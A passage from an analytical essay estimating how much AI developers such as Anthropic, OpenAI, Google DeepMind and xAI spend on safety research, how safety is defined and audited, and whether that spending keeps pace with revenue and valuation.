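The 6 per cent is a share of Anthropic's AI R&D compute, not of all its computing power, much of which serves customers. If R&D used half of all computing power that week, safety research used 3 per cent of the total. If R&D used three quarters, safety research used 4.5 per cent. The 5 per cent in Gan's model is a share of all computing power.

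Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI. If R&D accounted for between half and three quarters of that, and the July week was typical, computing for safety research cost roughly $300 million to $450 million in the quarter, or $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion a year. That would be more than governments and philanthropists together spend on AI safety, and about three or four times what Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2023 ($433 million). Salaries would add to the total.

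The July week may not have been typical. If a large training run had raised the total used for R&D by half and safety research had stayed the same, safety's share would have dropped from 6 to 4 per cent. A single week is also too short to show a trend. Anthropic describes the measurements as prototypes and says it would expect the numbers to change if developers agreed to slow down.

Anthropic published two longer documents in 2026 that bear on its safety spending. One is its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, which it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. In it, the company explains that it is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake will elect most of the board. These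 rules influence who decides how much to spend on safety, but they do not set an amount. Gan quotes the filing's description of the company's computing power as "a single, fungible pool". Anthropic divides this pool among research, model development, serving customers and internal use, a list that does not include safety as a separate item.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* assesses the company against five goals. The first is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved", and the second is that safety becomes universal practice, backed by law. In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith. Goals like these matter more than spending, since a company could spend heavily on safety research that achieves nothing. But progress towards them cannot show whether Anthropic gives safety a growing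 share of its resources. Anthropic plans to publish the report every year, so it would be a natural place to repeat the July measurement.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team to work on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had "secured to date", to be used over the next four years.

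The pledge covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and nothing it acquired later, though many people took it as a promise of a fifth of all the company's computing power. By You's estimate, OpenAI's spending on computing triples every year. The next table is based on the assumptions that OpenAI's computing power has grown at the same rate and that the team always had the full 20 units.

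| Years after the pledge | OpenAI's computing power (July 2023 = 100) | Pledged amount | Pledged amount as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 1 | 300 | 20 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 20 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 20 | 0.2% |

Over the whole four years, the pledge would come to about 1.1 per cent of OpenAI's available computing power. To keep the share at 20 per cent, the company would have had to increase the team's computing power 81-fold. Chips also improve, so tripling spending probably buys more than three times the computing power, which would make the share shrink even faster. However, "secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. The share would then have started higher than the table suggests, but it would still have shrunk.

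The team apparently received much less than this. In May 2024, Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that its computing power had never come close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. They also said that nobody had made clear how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent in each, or very little at first and most of it in the last year. If it meant 5 units a year, the total would be about 0.3 per cent of the computing power in the table.

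Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had just resigned in protest, but his account agrees with what Fortune's sources said. It also limits how far Anthropic's caution applies, because even if safety research may need less computing power than training does, this team needed more than it got.

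Reported numbers of safety staff at OpenAI rose and then fell. Aschenbrenner, who later joined the superalignment team, put the company's alignment team at about seven people in March 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at OpenAI and that about 16 remained. The two men were counting different groups, which partly explains the increase from seven to 30. Kokotajlo used the same definition for both of his figures, but he had left OpenAI over safety concerns, and the company defended its record.

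In October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, made a much larger pledge of $25 billion toward curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Its announcement did not specify how much would go to each cause or by when. As with the 2023 pledge, the total could amount to a small share each year if the foundation spreads it over a long period. The money is separate from whatever the company spends on making its own models safe.

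### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team is the company's main group working on existential risk. Rohin Shah and other leaders of the team wrote in August 2024 that it had grown by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent so far in 2024, so it had almost doubled in less than two years. They did not give the number of people, so the percentages do not show how large the team was or what share of the company's researchers worked on safety.

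Reported safety spending can include work that has little to do with existential catastrophe, as Meta's figures show. In 2021, Meta, then called Facebook, said that more than 40,000 people worked on safety and security and that it had spent more than $13 billion in those areas since 2016. Most of that effort went into problems such as removing harmful posts and fake accounts. In November 2023, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members into its generative AI group, where it said they would continue to work on responsible AI. Outsiders could not tell from the reorganisation whether that work had grown or shrunk.

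The Washington Post reported in February 2026, citing people familiar with the company, that xAI's safety team had consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. xAI was growing fast during that period. Several people had left the team by early 2026, so its size can change a lot within months.

Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the field's growth, estimated in September 2025 that about 600 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety, including those at AI companies. Even if half of them worked for the five developers discussed here, each developer would have had an average of 60, while OpenAI and Anthropic alone employed several thousand people. McAleese's count excludes people who work on security, content moderation or ordinary product quality.

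### What counts as safety?

A developer could raise its reported safety share without doing anything differently, just by counting more of its work as safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates what a full disclosure of computing power might look like, using hypothetical percentages that no company has reported. In the example, capabilities R&D (work that makes models more capable) takes 64 per cent, other R&D 4 per cent, safeguard classifiers 4 per cent and serving customers 21 per cent, while 7 per cent is idle. These figures are useful for showing how much the reported safety share can depend on which work is counted.

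| What the company counts as safety | Share of all computing power | Share of R&D and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Other R&D only | 4% | 6% |
| Also safeguard classifiers | 8% | 11% |
| Also a tenth of capabilities R&D, as work that serves both purposes | 14% | 20% |

The company does the same work in every row. Even the lowest figure may be too high, because R&D that does little for capabilities could be for something other than safety, such as a new payment system.

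There is a good case for counting safeguard classifiers as safety spending, since they can stop someone from using a model to make a biological weapon. But they need more computing power as they check more conversations, so a developer that sells more will use more computing power on them even if it cares no more about safety than before. Including them therefore makes it harder to tell whether the company's priorities have changed.

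Monitoring a company's own AI agents raises a similar question. In August 2026, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents and found that a live monitoring system had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews what agents have already done. Each week it marks about 100,000 transcripts for closer examination, and a person reviews the 50 or so most serious. This is safety work, though hardly research, and its apparent size would depend heavily on the measure used because machines do nearly all of it.

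Security consists mostly of people, procedures and equipment, so a measure based on computing power captures little of it. Security can greatly reduce catastrophic risk if it prevents criminals or a hostile government from stealing a dangerous model. However, a developer would protect its models even if it had no interest in safety, because they are its most valuable property.

Training a model to behave well is the hardest work to classify, because it also improves the product. Anthropic's safety figure excludes work that makes models both safer and more capable. Dean and Larsen likewise count work as capabilities R&D if it helps capabilities at all. Under these definitions, some of the most useful safety work of the past few years might not count as safety spending. Counting everything that makes a model safer would instead inflate the figure.

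In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a standard definition for rules that would limit how much computing power companies use to improve capabilities. They want a definition that slows progress when a limit applies, that companies cannot evade by relabelling their work, and that experts can apply without much disagreement. They reject counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work, although this would meet all three conditions, because they think companies should be free to use the rest of their computing power for safety and because giving outsiders access to models spreads power and information more widely.

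When a case is doubtful, Westover and Sheffield prefer to count it as capabilities work. They also consider it unimportant how the definition treats activities that use little computing power. Both choices make sense for a speed limit, because counting capabilities work as safety work would let dangerous research continue. But the resulting disclosures would underestimate safety work, and work that relies more on people than on chips would barely appear. If the rule proves too hard to apply, they suggest that regulators could stop exempting narrow safety work altogether, in which case the disclosures would not show a safety share at all.

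Definitions also make it hard to compare companies with a target. Gan cites a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that developers should devote at least a third of their AI R&D budgets to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6 per cent is far below that, but it is a share of computing power rather than money, and it excludes work on ethical use and any work that serves two purposes. A broader count in dollars would certainly give a higher figure, but probably not one near a third, because computing is such a large part of a developer's costs.

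### How could outsiders check the figures?

Anthropic measured and reported its own share. According to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the disclosure, an outsider could verify it only if the company published its category definitions along with the figures. Somebody would also have to rerun the sorting software on a random sample of computing jobs. Anthropic says it will bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them about as much access as its internal risk assessment teams have. Their work would include monitoring the published measurements.

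The AI Futures Project wants every frontier developer to report regularly how much of its computing power goes to AI R&D, safety research and customers. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that independent auditors check these reports, ideally with government support. The main purpose is to make a slowdown enforceable. If a company agreed to use no more than 10 per cent of its computing power for AI R&D, for example, its rivals would want proof. The reports would also show what share each company uses for safety research.

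An auditor would need to confirm that the company uses its disclosed computing power as it says, and that it has no undisclosed computing power. A reported safety share could be accurate for every listed data centre but still be wrong overall if the company rented an unlisted one for capabilities research.

Under the procedure Dean and Larsen describe, the company logs each job, recording the kind of chip, the hours it ran, the person responsible, and the code and data used. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit. AI systems and people then sort the jobs into categories, and the company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It also publishes an estimate of the error and short descriptions of, say, 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities R&D. Larger projects are more likely to be chosen, so a company that had labelled a big training run as safety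 research would run a serious risk of exposure.

They recommend starting with the safety framework that California's law SB 53 already requires of large developers, and later moving the figures into financial disclosures, where false statements carry heavier penalties. Even then, executives might lie, or employees might hide projects from executives. A company might also follow the wording of the definitions but defeat their purpose, for instance by paying an outside firm to do its capabilities research.

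Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version of their procedure would fail against a company determined to cheat. With further measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent. That may be accurate enough to detect a fall in capabilities R&D from 66 to 20 per cent of computing power, the kind of change they have in mind, but it is much less useful for measuring safety research. If the error is 6 per cent of a company's total computing power, it is larger than Anthropic's entire safety share, and an auditor could not tell whether that share had doubled or disappeared. But a company has less reason to cheat while no limit applies, so a voluntary disclosure might be more accurate.

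Secrecy is another obstacle, because rivals could benefit from knowing how a company divides its computing power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how an independent evaluator and a developer have dealt with a similar problem. METR examined internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could remove any confidential information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it.

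An auditor could confirm a safety share on the same terms, without making the job logs public. A single percentage reveals much less than the evidence Anthropic removed. But readers would also need the definitions to tell which row of the table above the percentage belonged to.

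## Has safety spending kept pace with developers' revenue and valuation?

The growth models predict that safety's share of spending rises as people get richer. Testing this requires figures from two dates that use the same definition of safety and the same denominator. AI developers have published almost no such figures, but their revenues, costs and valuations are now fairly well known, so one can at least calculate how fast safety spending would have had to grow to keep up.

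### The elasticity test

Safety's share of a total rises only if safety grows faster than the total. An elasticity measures this, as it did for the value of life. A developer's revenue can grow tenfold in a year, though, and for changes that large economists compare logarithms instead of percentages:

elasticity = ln(safety now / safety before) / ln(total now / total before).

As before, an elasticity above one means a rising share. Below one, the share falls even if safety spending is growing fast.

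Suppose a developer's safety staff triple while its revenue grows tenfold. The elasticity of safety staff with respect to revenue is ln 3 / ln 10, or about 0.48, and the number of safety staff per dollar of revenue falls by 70 per cent. If each safety researcher also costs twice as much, counting pay and computing power, safety spending grows sixfold. The elasticity of spending is then about 0.78, and safety's share of revenue falls by 40 per cent. If the company's total computing bill grows only fivefold, safety spending rises by a fifth relative to that bill. Whether safety has kept pace therefore depends on whether it is measured by staff or spending, and on the total it is compared with.

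### Revenue, research spending and valuation

Anthropic's figures are the most reliable because they come from the accounts in its stock-market filing. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss*). Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

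Computing is Anthropic's largest cost. In *'We must pay Google the difference'*, Dina (2026) puts it at $7.33 billion in 2025, three times the 2024 figure. This includes the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research alone in 2025, but it relied on press reports from before the company's filing. Those reports implied total expenses of $9.7 billion, while the filing showed $12.65 billion.

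OpenAI has not published its accounts, but the blogger Ed Zitron obtained its audited statements for 2024 and 2025 and released figures from them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, on his site Where's Your Ed At. The Financial Times independently verified the documents, according to *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026). OpenAI's research and development spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, as RTTNews also reports. For 2026, the only available figures are quarterly revenues reported in the press. *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, gives about $6.7 billion for the second quarter and $10 billion for the third.

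Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are not directly comparable. When a cloud company such as Amazon sells access to Claude, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its share of some partners' sales. Comparing each company with its own past avoids this problem.

Valuations have risen about as fast as revenues. Sacra's analyst profile *Anthropic* lists the company's valuation as $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion that September, $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024 and $500 billion a year later. By May 2026 it was valued at $852 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. In November, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic hoped to start trading at $1.4 trillion, according to The Straits Times's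 *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

| Developer and period | Revenue | Computing or R&D spending | Valuation | Safety figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | $0.04 billion | $0.43 billion (computing) | missing | missing |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $0.39 billion | about $2.4 billion (computing) | missing | missing |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion (computing) | $183 billion in September | missing |
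| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | $18.8 billion (computing) | $965 billion in May | 6% of AI R&D compute, one week in July |
| OpenAI, 2023 | missing | missing | missing | about 7 alignment staff; pledge of 20% of computing power secured by July |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7 billion | $7.8 billion (R&D) | $157 billion in October | about 30 AGI safety staff, then 16 by August |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $19.2 billion (R&D) | $500 billion in October | missing |
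| OpenAI, April to September 2026 | $16.7 billion | missing | $852 billion in May | missing |

The last column contains no amount of money for either company, and only one pair of figures with the same definition.

### What can be calculated

By Daniel Kokotajlo's count, OpenAI's AGI safety staff fell by almost half while the company's revenue was growing. The elasticity of safety staffing with respect to revenue was therefore negative, but the date of the higher count is too vague to calculate an exact value. xAI's safety team stayed at two or three people for most of 2025, so its elasticity was about zero if revenue grew.

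Google DeepMind's AGI safety team did much better, growing by 39 per cent in 2023, when the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, rose by about 9 per cent. That gives an elasticity of almost 4. But Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, and its AI research was probably growing far faster than its advertising sales, so the team may still have shrunk relative to the AI work it was meant to make safe. All three results also describe small teams, and a team's size is a poor measure of its money or computing power.

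Other kinds of spending allow better calculations, because the accounts give them for two periods.

| Spending | Period | Spending grew | Revenue grew | Elasticity | Spending as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research and development | 2024 to 2025 | 2.5 times | 3.5 times | 0.71 | from 211% to 147% |
| OpenAI, sales and marketing | 2024 to 2025 | 5.2 times | 3.5 times | 1.30 | from 30% to 44% |
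| Anthropic, computing | first nine months of 2025 to same months of 2026 | 4.3 times | 13.1 times | 0.57 | from 172% to 57% |

OpenAI's spending on marketing grew faster than its revenue, as spending on a luxury does, while its research spending grew more slowly than revenue. None of these rows measures safety spending, but they limit how it can have changed. If safety's share of OpenAI's research budget stayed the same in 2025, its share of revenue fell by 30 per cent. To keep its share of revenue, safety would have needed a 44 per cent larger share of the research budget. For safety to keep pace at Anthropic, its share of computing power would have had to triple in a single year. If the July week was typical and safety research took 3 to 4.5 per cent of all computing power, its share a year earlier would have been only 1 to 1.5 per cent. That is possible, but there is no sign of such a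 change.

Anthropic's spending on safety computing has almost certainly fallen as a share of its revenue since 2023. The company spent more than ten times its revenue on all computing that year, but only 58 per cent of it in the third quarter of 2026. For safety computing to have kept the same share of revenue, Anthropic would have had to spend only about $1 million on it in 2023, and a company founded to do safety research almost certainly spent more than that. But nearly everything a start-up buys before it has customers later falls as a share of revenue. Safety's share of research spending would be a much better guide, but nobody outside the company can say whether that has risen or fallen.

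Valuation gives a similar picture. Based on Futurum Group's figures for annualised revenue, Anthropic was worth about 27 times its yearly sales in February 2026 and 21 times in May. At the $1.4 trillion valuation it hoped for, and with Sacra's estimate of $80 billion in annualised revenue at the end of October, the multiple would be about 18. A company that served only its shareholders would base the share of revenue it spends on safety on this multiple, not on its size. With the invented risk figures used earlier for such a company, the best share would have fallen from nearly 7 per cent to a little over 4 per cent while the company's valuation almost quadrupled.

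### Why might the share be flat or falling?

Low safety spending is consistent with the growth model, since its planner gives up nothing for safety before the turning date. This could explain why a developer's safety share is small, but not why it falls. The model also concerns the wealth of society as a whole, not the sales of one industry. In the simulation, average consumption grows by only about 4 per cent between 2024 and 2026, so the wealth effect should barely have changed anyone's safety share.

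A rising hazard would justify more safety spending even if wealth did not change. Anthropic wrote in its November filing, Rijo reports, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its own safety framework for AI dramatically accelerating AI research. On 10 November the company said it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. If its safety share does not rise in the following year, it will be hard to argue that Anthropic was merely waiting for the danger to grow before spending more.

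Revenue may also be a poor measure of how rich these companies are, because their expenses can match or exceed it. Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, slightly more than its revenue, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to 金融界, citing the Wall Street Journal.

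However, Anthropic at least has the money to spend more on safety. It held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, more than 70 times the rough estimate of its annual spending on computing for safety research. It also owes $69.8 billion over the following twelve months under its computing contracts and leases, but doubling its safety computing would add less than 3 per cent to that. It may well be short of chips, though. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts at prices well above those in its long-term ones, which few companies would do if they had chips to spare. If a shortage of chips is holding back safety research, safety's share should rise once the cheaper long-term capacity arrives.

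A company might also need to spend less because AI has made safety research cheaper. Anthropic's engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to a company post quoted by R&D World. More code doesn't necessarily mean more research results, but if safety researchers gained even half as much, a team of the same size could do several times as much work. This explanation fits the finding that safety makes up a larger share of AI-led research than of other research.

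I would not lean on it heavily, though.

Capability researchers use the same tools, so the danger may grow as fast as the means of reducing it. Anthropic warns investors that AI-accelerated research could make its models' capabilities advance faster than its safety measures, according to Almazora. Cheaper research also does not always lower spending, because a company that runs three times as many safety tests at half the cost each spends more than before. Outsiders could check this explanation by looking at results. If each new model goes through more tests and fewer serious faults turn up after its release, a falling share is nothing to worry about.

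Hiring may lag behind revenue. No company can find thirteen times as many good safety researchers in a year, especially when only about 600 people in the world work full time on technical AI safety. If hiring is the obstacle, safety's share of revenue should fall during a boom and recover when growth slows. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), so on this explanation safety's share should have risen over those two months. But OpenAI's quarterly performance was also nearly 20 per cent below its own projections, and a company in that position may cut costs instead.

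Finally, companies may have no wealth effect. The best test would be a windfall, because new money makes a company richer without making its existing models more dangerous. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, but its only safety measurement dates from July, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. The July figure could still serve as a baseline for the planned share sale. If safety research still takes about 6 per cent of AI R&D compute a year after the sale, under the same definitions, that would be evidence against a wealth effect. A rise would be harder to interpret, since new laws or a frightening incident could also cause one.

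A company whose safety share stayed flat after a windfall would not necessarily be indifferent to safety, because it might want to spend more but fear losing the race. An agreement that slowed every leading developer would distinguish fear from indifference, because only a company that had been holding back out of fear would then raise its safety share without being told to.

### Costs outside the safety budget

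Some of a developer's largest sacrifices for safety may be sales it never makes, which appear in no budget.

According to Sacra, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same underlying model but have different safeguards, and only approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences can get Mythos. Anthropic loses what other customers would have paid for Mythos, but the loss is probably modest, since most of them can buy Fable. The restriction also protects Anthropic from liability.

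The cost of refusing a contract is easier to estimate. In February 2026 Anthropic would not let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department, which had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million the year before, responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. The whole contract was worth less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though the label also threatened its business with other defence contractors. It is debatable whether the refusal counts as protection against existential catastrophe, since it concerned civil liberties and the reliability of weapons at least as much as human survival.

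Anthropic also estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. It had not cut off all of these customers. Doing so would have reduced its revenue by more than it probably spent on computing for safety research over the same period, which was roughly $0.6 billion to $0.8 billion. The lost profit would have been smaller than the lost revenue, however, and many of the breaches may have had nothing to do with dangerous uses.

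The main evidence on the other side is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to remove from its safety framework its commitments to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. A promise like that is a form of safety spending, because it has an expected cost even if the pause never comes. If a pause had kept revenue at its third-quarter level for one more quarter, instead of letting it grow by another 47 per cent, Anthropic would have lost about $8 billion in sales. If the chance of such a pause was 10 per cent a year, the promise had an expected cost of $800 million a year, around half of what the company probably spends on computing for safety research. Dropping the promise would not have changed the 6 per cent figure.

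Anthropic withdrew the promise in the same month that it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, more than six times its valuation eleven months earlier. A wealth effect should have made the promise easier to keep, so competition with other developers explains the decision better. R&D World reports that Anthropic raised the idea of a pause in AI development again in mid-2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does. He also thinks that Anthropic is downplaying to investors how much it would pay for safety. If he is right, its public documents understate its willingness to make sacrifices, but investors who buy shares based on those documents may later resist those sacrifices.
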